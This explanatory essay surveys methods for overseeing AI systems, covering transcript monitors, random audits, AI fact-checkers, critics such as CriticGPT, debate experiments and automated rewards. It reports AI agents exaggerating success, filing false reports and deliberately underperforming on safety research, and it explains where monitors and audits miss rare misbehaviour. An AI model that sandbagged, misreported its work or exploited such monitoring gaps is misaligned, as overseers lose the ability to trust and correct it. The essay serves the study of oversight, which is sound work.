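A summary is quicker to read, but one written by the agent has the same weakness as the closing report. Another model can instead read the full log and pass on only the suspicious cases. OpenAI now monitors all of Astra's tool use this way, inside the company and for customers, and acknowledges a "significant compute cost". With GPT-5.5, OpenAI tested its monitor on 21 real transcripts that staff had labelled as serious misbehaviour, and the monitor rated them as serious 97.6% of the time. It rated 63 borderline cases as serious 69% of the time.

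OpenAI's staff mainly reviewed transcripts that the monitor had rated as serious. An exaggerated claim of success usually counts as minor, so a person would rarely have seen one. The monitor could also rate unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour too low for staff to review them. When OpenAI removed a category of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions, the monitor still flagged 95% of the serious cases as at least moderately bad but rated fewer than half of them as serious. OpenAI was working on extra stages to show people unusual minor cases.

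These monitors also rely on the chain of thought, and OpenAI found that Astra's is less revealing than those of its predecessors. Commands alone are often enough to reveal drastic actions, such as destroying data. They are less useful when an agent does mediocre work, because deliberate underperformance and lack of ability can produce the same commands. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that Astra had done poorer work on some safety research without saying so.

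A third option is to audit a random sample in depth, with an expert who reruns the work and checks each claim. If a share $f$ of reports is false and an audit always finds out, the chance that $n$ audits expose at least one false report is

$$1-(1-f)^n$$

If $f$ is 2.1%, the share of GPT-5's responses that the monitor flagged, 100 audits would have an 88% chance of exposing at least one false report. For a problem as rare as Astra's serious misbehaviour (0.063% of tasks), a 95% chance of finding at least one case would require about 4,750 audits. At an hour each, these would take one expert more than two and a half years. Random audits are therefore good for estimating how often a common problem occurs but poor at finding rare ones.

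Audits during training can also change what the model learns. Suppose a false report of success earns a reward of 1 if it goes unnoticed and a penalty of $P$ if an audit exposes it, while an honest admission of failure earns $h$. If the chance of exposure is $q$, honesty pays better when

$$(1-q)-qP<h,\quad\text{that is,}\quad q>\frac{1-h}{1+P}$$

With no reward for admitting failure and a penalty of 1, auditors would have to expose more than half of all false reports. With a reward of 0.5 for admitting failure and a penalty of 4, exposing just over 10% is enough. A developer can therefore make up for scarce audits by rewarding honest admissions, as OpenAI did with GPT-5. But $q$ is the chance that an audit happens multiplied by the chance that it uncovers the falsehood. If auditors can't detect some kind of false claim, $q$ is zero for it, and no penalty will discourage it. A heavy penalty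 also makes any specific claim risky, so a model might learn to write vague reports instead of accurate ones.

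## Giving raters evidence, explanations or verdicts on facts

An agent's log lets a rater compare the agent's report with what it did. To check a claim about the world, a rater needs a source instead, and an AI system can search for one. It can then show the rater the pages it found, an argument based on those pages, or just its verdict. A verdict is the quickest to read, but the rater has to decide whether to trust a second AI system.

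*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, compared these options using 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini, then called Bard, gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. "Complementarity" means that people and an AI system are more accurate together than either is alone.

### How the AI fact-checker works

The researchers trained a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro on fact-checks written by skilled raters. The model splits a sentence into separate claims. For example, it would split a sentence calling strawberries a good source of vitamin C into the claims that they contain the vitamin and that the amount is a large part of what a person needs. It then searches the web for evidence for and against each claim, copies out the most relevant quotes, explains what they imply and gives each claim a verdict. The sentence counts as accurate only if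 every claim does. A separate program checks that the quotes match the search results word for word, which prevents the model from inventing quotes, though it can still pick misleading ones.

The AI did all this 50 times for each sentence, because a language model's output varies between attempts. On average, about 33 attempts passed the format check, and their majority verdict became the AI's rating. Its confidence was the share of those attempts that agreed with the majority. If 20 of 33 attempts called a sentence accurate, the AI rated it accurate with 61% confidence. This confidence matched the AI's actual accuracy fairly well.

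Jain and colleagues compared the AI with 475 participants recruited through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. The participants could search the web but had no AI assistance, and each sentence received about 5.5 ratings. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time and majority votes 80.6%, though an appendix gives 84.7% for majority votes. The AI was right 87.7% of the time.

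### Why less accurate people can still help

Jain and colleagues then combined the two. They accepted the AI's rating when its confidence was above 62% and used the people's majority vote otherwise. This sent 280 sentences to people. On these, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time and people 71.3%, so the accuracy of the combination was

$$0.877+\frac{280}{1918}\,(0.713-0.605)\approx 0.893$$

This is a small but statistically significant improvement on the AI alone (p = 0.012), a net gain of about 30 correctly rated sentences. People were also less accurate on the 280 sentences than on the rest, but their accuracy fell much less than the AI's. On the other 1,638, the AI was right about 92% of the time, and replacing its ratings with people's would have lowered accuracy.

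In a later round, 264 people saw the AI's search results and quotes while rating uncertain sentences. Their majority vote was right on 84.5% of the same 280 sentences, which raised the combined accuracy to 91.3%.

Even this combination gets roughly 170 sentences wrong. The AI was confident about roughly 125 of them, so no person would see those. If a developer used such ratings for RLHF, the policy could gain reward from most of these errors without convincing a human rater.

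The researchers chose the 62% threshold because it gave nearly the best result on these same sentences, and they did not test it on separate data. This makes the combination look somewhat better than it would on new sentences. But the combination also beat the AI alone at a range of thresholds below 74%, so its advantage doesn't depend on choosing exactly 62%.

### What the rater should see

To find out which kind of assistance works best, Jain and colleagues split participants into ten groups of about 72. One group had no assistance, and the others saw different parts of the AI's output. The table shows the percentage of individual ratings that were right on the 280 uncertain sentences.

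| Shown to raters | All 280 | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.3 | 71.3 | 61.5 |
| Search results and quotes | 73.3 | 79.3 | 64.0 |
| Search results, quotes, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8 | 86 | about 45 |

(The 45% is not a published figure but follows from the other two in its row.)

Only search results with quotes improved people's accuracy when the AI was right without detectably reducing it when the AI was wrong. Adding reasoning and verdicts made people more accurate when the AI was right, but when it was wrong they over-relied on it and did much worse than people without help. Under-reliance, which means rejecting the AI when it is right, persisted in every group. Even with full reasoning and verdicts, people got about one in seven of the sentences wrong where the AI was right.

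An overall verdict alone did not cause statistically significant over-reliance, but a verdict with a confidence score did. Search results without the selected quotes made no difference, perhaps because raters ignored them. One group saw two AI-written arguments, one that the sentence was accurate and one that it was not. These raters scored 64.9%, no better than people without help. The AI had not been trained to argue both sides, and this group had to read twice as much text as any other group.

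The table also shows why evidence alone works better on sentences that the AI often gets wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict to the evidence raises raters' accuracy by about 7 points when the AI is right and lowers it by about 19 when the AI is wrong. If these rates stayed the same on other sentences, adding verdicts would improve accuracy only where the AI is right more than about 74% of the time. On those sentences, the AI alone would be about as accurate as a single person with either kind of help, so a developer would have little reason to ask that person.

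Low effort did not fully explain the over-reliance. In a further test, Jain and colleagues offered raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if at least 80% of their ratings were right. The bonus raised unassisted raters' accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong from 61.4% to 67.1%, but raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still relied on it too much.

Nor did the assistance save time. Every version made raters slower than they were without it, and search results alone slowed them most.

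### When raters gain experience

A third wave had about 470 people per group, many of whom had already done this task or similar ones for other teams. Without assistance, individual ratings were right 82.7% of the time across all the sentences, compared with 75.1% in the first wave. Evidence no longer improved accuracy on the uncertain sentences, and the full output, with reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores, lowered it from 74.1% to 70.0% (p = 0.004). Deferring to the AI, which was right only 60.5% of the time, could reduce these raters' accuracy more because they were more accurate on their own.

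In this wave, the combination of people and AI still scored higher than the AI alone, which reached 87.7%. The combination reached 90.3% with unassisted people, 90.5% when people had evidence and 88.9% when they had the full output.

Some of the earlier rise from 89.3% to 91.3% was probably due to practice. The 89.3% came from the first wave, whereas the round with evidence was open to people who had already taken part, and Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice may have helped. When both groups were practised, evidence added only 0.2 points. The six-point benefit in the table is more convincing because those groups worked over the same few days and had no members in common.

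A developer would therefore have to keep testing the assistance as its raters improve. Assistance that helps a newcomer from Prolific could worsen the judgments of a contractor who has checked facts for a year.

### Explanations that mislead when they are wrong

Explanations were already dangerous with older models. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) gave 80 people deliberately tricky claims based on Wikipedia. People who saw only the claim were right 59% of the time. Accuracy rose to 73% with ten Wikipedia passages and to 74% with a short explanation by ChatGPT. People took one minute per claim with the explanation and two and a half with the passages, so explanations seem better at first sight.

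The picture changes when the claims are divided by whether ChatGPT's explanation reached the right answer:

| Shown to participants | Explanation right | Explanation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61 | 49 |
| Passages | 79 | 54 |
| Explanation | 87 | 35 |
| Passages and explanation | 87 | 43 |
| Arguments for and against | 73 | 56 |

People with a wrong explanation did worse than those with no help. The explanations were right 78% of the time, so people would have scored slightly higher by always accepting them. Giving people both the passages and an explanation took longer and was not significantly better than giving them either alone. Each group had only 16 people, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

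Asking ChatGPT to argue both sides reduced over-reliance but made people less accurate when the ordinary explanation would have been right, because a model can argue well for a falsehood. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins. He was third in the supporting argument and fifth in the opposing one, and both rankings were attributed to Wikipedia. A participant who didn't already know his rank had no way to tell which was right.

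When people did reject a wrong explanation, the most common reason was that it contradicted itself. One explanation called a claim about a judge's death and burial false, then gave details that confirmed it. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment, with 308 people, in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while visible inconsistencies reduced reliance on wrong ones. But training can remove these inconsistencies, as it did in the reading experiment by Wen and colleagues.

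Kim and colleagues also found that people relied less on wrong answers when the response included sources. Two experiments from 2026 examined more closely how people use such evidence.

In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), participants checked facts that an AI had extracted from articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the facts were wrong. One group had the whole article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and a third had an AI explanation. People with the paragraphs were faster than people with the whole article and about as accurate. People with explanations were also fast, but they missed more errors. But the researchers had told the AI to justify every answer, including the wrong ones. Although it sometimes objected, an AI with these instructions is more misleading than one trained to find mistakes.

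The other experiment is more favourable to explanations. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 people judge an AI's verdicts on eight claims, with two evidence documents one click away on the same screen. Participants who also got an explanation of the verdict accepted wrong verdicts 39% of the time, compared with 32% for those who got an explanation of the AI's uncertainty and 36% for those who got neither. These differences were not significant.

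Warren and colleagues suggest that easily accessible evidence protects people from misleading explanations. In their study, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, whereas in earlier studies only 10% to 28% clicked on links to outside sources. But explanations still reduced the share of people who opened every document, from 83% to just over half.

Their task also made caution easier than it is for most raters, because participants could ask for more research instead of accepting the verdict. In an early version, participants had to call each claim true or false, and the researchers noticed that they read the evidence and largely ignored the AI. Raters may be right to do that, but the researchers wanted to study how people use the AI, so they changed the task.

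### Dividing other kinds of work by confidence

Two follow-up projects, both led by Jain, tested whether the combination works beyond fact-checking. The first, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), used questions on facts, science, long texts and deception. The model, GPT-5-mini, was right 68.9% of the time, and the majority vote of people was right 49.9% of the time. Dividing the questions between the model and people by confidence raised accuracy to 69.3%, a gain that was not statistically significant. On the deception tasks, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

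Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, provide a useful way of seeing how much room there is for improvement. Let $H$ and $A$ be 1 when the people's vote and the AI's answer are right, and 0 when they are wrong:

$$\Omega = P(H=1, A=0), \qquad R = P(H=0, A=1)$$

The opportunity $\Omega$ is the share of cases where people would correct the AI, and the risk $R$ is the share where they would replace its right answer with a wrong one. A perfect rule for choosing between the AI's answer and the human answer would beat the more accurate of the two by the smaller of $\Omega$ and $R$. A real rule improves on the AI only if it sends people more cases where they would correct the AI than cases where they would introduce an error.

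Shi and colleagues compared unassisted people with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 3,957 questions and found that $\Omega$ was 12.7% and $R$ was 15.5%. A perfect rule would therefore have raised accuracy from 65.3% to 78.0%. The rules they tested averaged 0.3 points below the better single source, even though the researchers counted only the best-performing rule in each of 260 set-ups. Confidence scores didn't reliably identify the questions on which the other source was the better choice.

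Questions that people can answer with a web search were an exception. On 240 of these, Sonnet was right 81.2% of the time and people 80.4%, and the best rule for combining them reached 86.2%. With Gemini 3 Flash, which scored 89.2% alone, the best rule added less than half a point. So dividing the work between people and a model by confidence can help with facts, but probably less as models improve. Jain and colleagues' fact-checker used a model from 2024, and a current one would presumably make fewer mistakes for people to correct.

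Assistance often did harm in these projects too. On the web-search questions, showing people up to three possible answers from Sonnet lowered their accuracy by 26 points. Sonnet had written these answers without searching the web, so people were choosing among its guesses. Across all tasks, on the questions that Sonnet got wrong by itself, people who saw such suggestions were right 21% of the time, compared with 37% for people who didn't. Shi and colleagues collected the groups separately and can't show that assignment was random, so some of the difference may have other causes.

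Developers can also let an AI judge search the web or decline to answer when it is unsure, instead of sending the case to a person. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes such a judge for factual answers, which sets its thresholds with a statistical bound. The bound converts the number of errors in a labelled sample into an upper limit on the true error rate. For example, if a judge makes no errors in 300 cases, its error rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. This is sounder than picking the threshold that looks best on the test data. But the limit applies only to cases like those in the sample, and RLHF changes the answers the judge has to assess.

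### What these accuracy figures leave out

Jain and colleagues had no direct access to the truth, so for each sentence they counted the majority label from three raters with special training in fact-checking as correct. They reviewed some of these labels and considered them very accurate. But the labels are probably least reliable on the 280 sentences that matter most here, since a sentence that is hard for the AI may be ambiguous or disputed. If trained raters and crowdworkers both trusted the same mistaken web page, the crowdworkers' rating would count as right and an AI that looked further would be marked wrong. Such shared mistakes could explain some of the crowdworkers' 11-point lead on these sentences.

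Single sentences are also easier to label than whole answers, which is why the researchers chose them. If raters have a 91.3% chance of labeling each sentence correctly, and their errors are independent, they will get every sentence in a ten-sentence answer right only 40% of the time. Raters with evidence labeled about 15 sentences an hour, so a ten-sentence answer would take one person about 40 minutes, while some of Google's contractors had three. Letting the AI rate the sentences it is confident about would cut this to about six minutes on average. Checking each sentence also can't reveal what is missing. For example, every sentence in an answer about a drug can be true even if the answer never mentions that pregnant women should avoid it.

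Evidence can help only if somebody has published it and the search finds it. In Si and colleagues' experiment, the ten retrieved passages contained everything needed to check 81.5% of the claims, even though all the claims came from Wikipedia. When something was missing, the accuracy of ChatGPT's explanations fell from 80% to 68%, and people's accuracy fell too. One participant accepted the false claim that the Bee Gees had toured eleven times after seeing passages that mentioned only a couple of tours.

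Many of the things raters have to judge are not on the web, such as whether an agent ran its tests or how a particular patient will respond to a drug. Searching for them will turn up nothing, whether the claim is true or false. Jain and colleagues let raters mark a sentence as unsupported, but counted this as a judgement that the sentence was inaccurate. That rule is reasonable for encyclopaedic facts, but applied to an agent's report it would penalise an honest account as much as an invented one.

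## AI critics, debates and automated checks

A rater can't learn from a web search whether an agent ran its tests, but a second AI system might detect that the agent's report contradicts its log. Developers can provide such help in three ways. Critics and debaters argue about the hidden property, and the rater still decides. A judge with tools measures that property, for instance by running the code. An automatic reward replaces the rater and gives the model points for passing tests or reaching a known answer.

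### Critics

In 2024 OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to find mistakes in ChatGPT's code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a user wanted a function that opens files only inside the directory `/safedir`. ChatGPT's code checked that the file's path started with `/safedir`, which looks sensible. CriticGPT quoted that line and flagged that a directory with a similar name would pass the check. A rater who might never have thought of this can confirm it in a minute by trying a path such as `/safedir-old/passwords`.

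Training a critic raises the original problem again, because a contractor who can't find a bug can't tell whether a critique has found it. McAleese and colleagues therefore had contractors insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and describe each one. They asked the contractors to choose bugs that the current critic missed at least a third of the time. The same contractors then ranked critiques of the altered code, so they already knew what a good critique should mention. The rest of the training was ordinary RLHF.

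For comparison, contractors from the pool that rated ChatGPT's answers also reviewed the code. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and took about 50 minutes per example. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT still caught far more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. McAleese and colleagues think this is mainly because the contractors wrote shorter reviews, and secondarily because they had gaps in their knowledge of particular Python libraries.

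Inserted bugs may differ from the ones models make, so the researchers also used bugs that ChatGPT had made itself and an earlier rater had noticed. Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques of these bugs in 63% of cases. For this figure, the paper's abstract compares CriticGPT's critiques with those written by humans, while OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) compares them with ChatGPT's.

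CriticGPT also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. Longer critiques found more real bugs and more imaginary ones. To control this, the researchers generated 28 critiques of each program and chose the one with the highest value of

$$s+\lambda n$$

where $s$ is the reward model's score, $n$ is the number of passages the critique objects to, and $\lambda$ determines how much extra objections count. Raising $\lambda$ catches more bugs at the price of more false alarms, and McAleese and colleagues don't know which balance would be best for RLHF.

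People working with CriticGPT started from its critique and could delete, edit or add comments. They often deleted comments but less often added them. These joint critiques were about as complete as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer invented problems, but more than critiques people wrote alone. According to OpenAI, other contractors preferred the joint critiques to people's unassisted ones more than 60% of the time.

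Another test used mostly non-code answers from ChatGPT's training data that one contractor had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem in such an answer, a contractor who read the critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, a second contractor rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time. This suggests that many ratings miss serious faults, but the gap probably exaggerates how many CriticGPT uncovered, because the 24% covers only answers it had objected to and OpenAI acknowledges that contractors sometimes believe invented problems.

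McAleese and colleagues also didn't train a model on ratings made with the critic's help. They assumed that catching more bugs would produce a better model, but noted that a critic could introduce consistent errors of its own. The theory of Lang and colleagues implies that a policy could learn to exploit those errors as it would a rater's.

CriticGPT saw only short pieces of code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a later OpenAI reviewer that can read a whole project and run code, so it can measure some properties before making claims about them. Given only the changed lines, GPT-5 found many important problems but raised many false alarms. It found more important problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could also read the project and run code, and training it specifically for reviewing helped further.

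Whether a comment is worth showing depends on what it costs to be wrong. Let $p$ be the chance that the comment is correct, $S$ the time a correct comment saves, $V$ the time a person needs to check it, and $F$ the further damage from a false alarm. In the formula that Trębacz and colleagues use, the comment is worthwhile if

$$pS-V-(1-p)F>0,\quad\text{that is,}\quad p>\frac{V+F}{S+F}$$

If a real bug would waste an hour, checking a comment takes five minutes and a false alarm wastes ten more, the comment is worth checking only if it has at least a 21% chance of being right. When the AI reviewer scores code during training, nobody has to read its comments, so $V$ is zero. OpenAI therefore allows its training checks to be oversensitive and makes the reviewer that people use more selective. It keeps the two separate partly because a model trained to satisfy an oversensitive checker may become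 too cautious or write in an odd style.

OpenAI reports that programmers changed their code after 52.7% of the AI reviewer's comments, and after 46% when its agent Codex had written all the code. Programmers may change code to satisfy a mistaken comment, so these percentages don't measure accuracy, and they leave out the bugs that the reviewer missed. Codex and the reviewer are the same underlying model, so the reviewer could overlook the same errors that Codex does. OpenAI monitors this by comparing the reviewer's results on human-written and AI-written code, and considers it similarly effective on both. It also warns against treating a clean review as a guarantee.

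A rater may find the critique as hard to judge as the code. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) suggests criticising the critique too. It argues that this is easier than writing the first critique, and reports experiments with people that support the claim. Debate is similar, but gives each side an opponent with a reason to expose its mistakes.

### Debates in which the judge can't read the text

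Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 having two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. The proposal works only if lies are harder to defend than to refute. To test this, researchers need a question they know the answer to and a judge who knows less than the debaters.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used hard questions about science-fiction stories from QuALITY, the dataset that Wen and colleagues later used. The judge saw the question and two answers, one right and one tempting but wrong, but not the story. Two debaters who had the story each defended one answer. They could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation, which the software verified and highlighted. The judge could therefore trust that the quotations were accurate, but not what the debaters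 said about them. If one debater quoted a misleading sentence, the other could quote the sentence that followed it in the story.

The judge gave a probability for each answer and decided when to stop. His score was

$$\log_2 p-0.05\,t$$

where $p$ is the probability he gave the correct answer and $t$ is the number of extra rounds he asked for. A judge who stays at 50% scores −1, and one who ends at 90% scores about −0.15 before the deduction for length. This formula rewards judges for reporting their real confidence and for stopping when another round would teach them little.

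Most of the debaters came from New York University's debate team. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after questioning a single adviser, whom the researchers assigned to argue for the wrong answer half the time. The adviser represents a worst case of RLHF, in which a model argues persuasively for its answer whether or not it is true. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and advisers, debate had no advantage.

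AI debaters did better a few months later in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a preference model picked the most persuasive. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with a single adviser and 60% with neither. In tests with AI judges, more persuasive debaters improved the judges' accuracy, but a more persuasive single adviser reduced it. Optimizing for approval in these debates gave more help to the debater arguing for the correct answer, because the other debater faced an opponent that could quote the story.

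Khan and colleagues concede that this depends on verified quotations. Without them, the debater with the wrong answer could make up a different story, and the judge could not tell which was real. Even with them, human judges most often erred because the debater with the right answer chose weak quotations.

### Debate outside the story experiments

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on COVID-19 claims about which people already had opinions. Half of the 68 judges held mainstream views and half were sceptical. GPT-4o argued both sides, citing sources the researchers supplied. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with a single adviser. When the adviser argued for the wrong answer, it changed the minds of judges who had started out right about half the time. Sceptical judges also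 did better with debate than with an adviser, but the difference was not statistically significant.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with a total of 507 people. The questions were about little-known science and technology, such as the safety of "mirror life", and the debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate (p = 0.028) and went from 51.3% to 48.8% after a session with an adviser.

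The table compares judges' final accuracy in the four studies, in percent.

| Study | Evidence supplied with the arguments | Debate | Single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Verified quotations | 84 | 74 |
| Khan and colleagues | Verified quotations | 88 | 78 |
| Rahman and colleagues | Citations to sources | 70.1 | 60.0 |
| Carro and colleagues | None | 57.6 | 48.8 |

Debate leads by about ten points each time, but accuracy is much lower where judges had less evidence they could rely on. The studies also differ in other ways; for example, Khan and colleagues trained their judges and kept only the better ones. Carro and colleagues' result is weaker than the 16-point rise suggests, because the people in the debate group started well below the 50% expected from guessing. Their percentages imply groups of about 90 and 80 people, so a nine-point difference in final accuracy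 could easily be chance.

Combining several judges seemed to help. When Carro and colleagues had groups vote after a debate, giving confident members more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate added nothing. Among AI judges assigned no opinions beforehand, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall could be due to chance (p = 0.068).

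A single adviser who is wrong half the time is an easy test for raters, because real models are usually right more often. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told 192 people that a chatbot was right most of the time and gave them questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The chatbot's answers were right 75% of the time. People spent about seven minutes on each question and were right 71% of the time, so they would have done better by always accepting the chatbot's answer.

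Half of these people had first read AI-written arguments for both answers. They were more accurate than the other half when the chatbot was wrong, but not significantly more accurate overall. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment in which people using a chatbot had outscored both the chatbot alone and people without it. On the experiment's factual questions, people who talked to the chatbot for longer did worse. Those using the chatbot may have succeeded mainly by answering what they knew and deferring to it on the rest, which will help less as models come to know more than their raters.

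Debate can still be useful when the judge is less accurate than the model. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and the judge picks the right side in 88% of debates, whether the model's answer is right or wrong. Accepting every answer would be more accurate than following the judge. But 45% of the answers the judge rejects are wrong, compared with only 1.5% of those the judge accepts, so the verdicts are a strong signal for training a reward model. If the judge were right in only 57.6% of debates, 13% of the rejected answers would be wrong, hardly more than the 10% among all answers.

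### Training with a critic

In these experiments, debate helped someone judge a finished answer, whereas Kenton and colleagues used it during training. When a weak AI judge scored their model's mathematics solutions without a critic, the model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that argued the solution was wrong. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of votes $r$ in its favour, and the critic's was $1-r$.

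With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy on new problems did not fall as it had with the judge alone. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic. Avoiding the decline matters more than the two extra points, because the developer no longer has to stop training at the right moment.

The critic could exploit the judge as well. In early runs its critiques grew longer and it won almost every time, because the judge favoured long arguments. If critics win whether or not a solution is right, the solver learns nothing from losing. Limiting critiques to 150 words or fewer solved the length problem, but may stop a critic from explaining a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues expect that debate training without such limits would normally end with debaters exploiting the judge.

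More capable models may also be harder to supervise with any of these methods. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a 2026 paper, reports that in a 2025 comparison of four oversight games, debate had the highest success rate at a fixed gap in ability, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

### Judges that measure

A judge with tools can check answers itself instead of relying on anyone's argument. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers and colleagues, 2025) describes one that compares two answers. A language model decides which tools suit the answers, runs them, and uses the results to choose the better answer. If no tool is suitable, an ordinary AI judge decides.

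The fact-checking tool is based on the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE), which Jerry Wei and colleagues published in 2024. SAFE splits an answer into single facts and rewrites each one to make sense on its own, for instance by replacing "he" with a name. It drops facts irrelevant to the question, then searches the web and has a language model decide whether the results support each remaining fact. Findeis and colleagues omitted the relevance step. Their tool doesn't separately check whether the web pages are reliable.

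One test of the judge used pairs of long answers to questions from LongFact, with factual errors added to one answer in each pair. GPT-4o with a short prompt picked the more accurate answer 63% of the time without search and 81% with it. With a longer prompt that told it to write its own answer first, search raised its accuracy only from 78% to 80%. The longer prompt alone therefore gave most of the improvement that search gave the simple judge, and it costs much less. Three human annotators averaged 76.8%, excluding the 18% of judgements in which they called a tie. Counting each tie as half right gives 72%.

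Letting AI judges run code made a larger difference. Findeis and colleagues paired correct solutions to programming competition problems with wrong ones written by GPT-4. Without tools, the judges preferred the correct program 26% to 42% of the time, worse than guessing, possibly because they favour code that resembles their own. When the judge with the longer prompt could run the code, its accuracy rose from 38% to 72%. On simple programming tasks, where judges were already right more than 97% of the time, tools reduced accuracy by up to nine percentage points.

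Tools were less useful for mathematics. On word problems that GPT-4o had failed to solve, the judge with tools reached only about 56%, and the longer prompt without tools did better. On another set of problems, the judge with tools did better. A calculator can confirm that 12 times 7 is 84 but not that the problem called for multiplying, which may explain some of the failures.

A user sometimes knows about a fault that an AI judge misses. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, took answers that users had complained about in real conversations. A model revised each answer twice, once with the complaint and once without. The larger of the two models tested fixed the problem in 89% of cases when it had the complaint and 70% when it didn't. A strong AI judge was then given the original question and both revisions, but not the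 complaint. It more often preferred the revision made without the complaint.

The researchers then looked only at cases where the revision made with the complaint had fixed the problem and the other revision had not. The judge chose the fixed answer in 34% of these cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. It could also declare a tie, so it didn't necessarily choose the faulty answer in the rest. Another AI judge had decided which answers were fixed, and its decisions on real conversations agreed only weakly with a human check.

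The results are more reliable for errors that the researchers planted, where that agreement was high. For these errors, the judge chose the fixed answer 55% of the time for the larger model and 81% for the smaller one. Models were also worse at judging repairs of errors that they couldn't find on their own. A critic or judge built from the same model as the policy may therefore miss the errors that the policy can't correct.

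### Rewards without a rater

For some tasks, developers can train a model with automated checks instead of human raters, so how convincing an output sounds doesn't affect the reward. For programming tasks, software runs each program the model writes against a set of tests and gives a reward of 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise. For mathematics, the software compares the model's final answer with a stored one.

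Kenton and colleagues used this exact-answer reward to test how well their model could do if final answers were marked perfectly. The model reached 77.3% on new problems, so adding a critic had closed about 45% of the gap between the result with the AI judge alone and this figure. But the difference between rewards on training problems and on new ones was larger with the exact-answer reward than with the AI judge, so a correct reward doesn't guarantee that a model learns a method that works on other problems.

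People still write the tests and reference answers that the software uses, and training does not take into account any property they leave out. The experiments with working but insecure programs showed that a program can pass every functional test and still let an attacker in. Similarly, when the software checks only the final answer, a model that reaches the right number through a faulty argument gets the full reward.

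A proof checker closes that gap for mathematics by checking the argument itself. In Lean, the most widely used language for this purpose, the author writes definitions, a statement and a proof as code. A small program then verifies that every step follows from the rules of logic and the accepted axioms. A developer can reward a model whenever the checker accepts its proof of a given statement, however long or strange the proof is.

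In October 2026, AI settled a major question in computer science by refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for $n$ variables satisfies a list of conditions, each of the form "this or this or this". Trying every choice takes about $2^n$ steps. The hypothesis was that, for some constant $\delta>0$, no algorithm can always solve the problem in fewer than about $2^{\delta n}$ steps. OpenAI released its AI's refutation on 26 October, according to The New York Times's *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). It came with a proof checked by the software Lean, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic posted its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), for which an internal Claude model had found the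 core algorithm without human input.

A rater reading a long proof of something most experts had thought false would have good reason to suspect a hidden mistake. If the proof is written in a formal language, an automated checker can settle whether it is valid, so the rater doesn't have to trust the AI or follow its argument. The rater still has to check that the formal statement expresses the intended claim.

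A small slip in the definitions or the final statement could make the result worthless. Suppose someone had defined $n$ as the length $L$ of the written formula instead of the number of variables. Writing $n$ different variable names takes at least about $n\log_2 n$ bits, so $n$ is at most roughly $L/\log_2 L$. Trying every choice then takes about $2^{L/\log_2 L}$ steps, and this exponent grows more slowly than $L$. The "refutation" would follow from this brute-force search, and Lean would accept it. The definitions and final statement are usually far shorter than the proof, so an expert can read them closely, but a contractor who doesn't know the field could easily miss such a slip.

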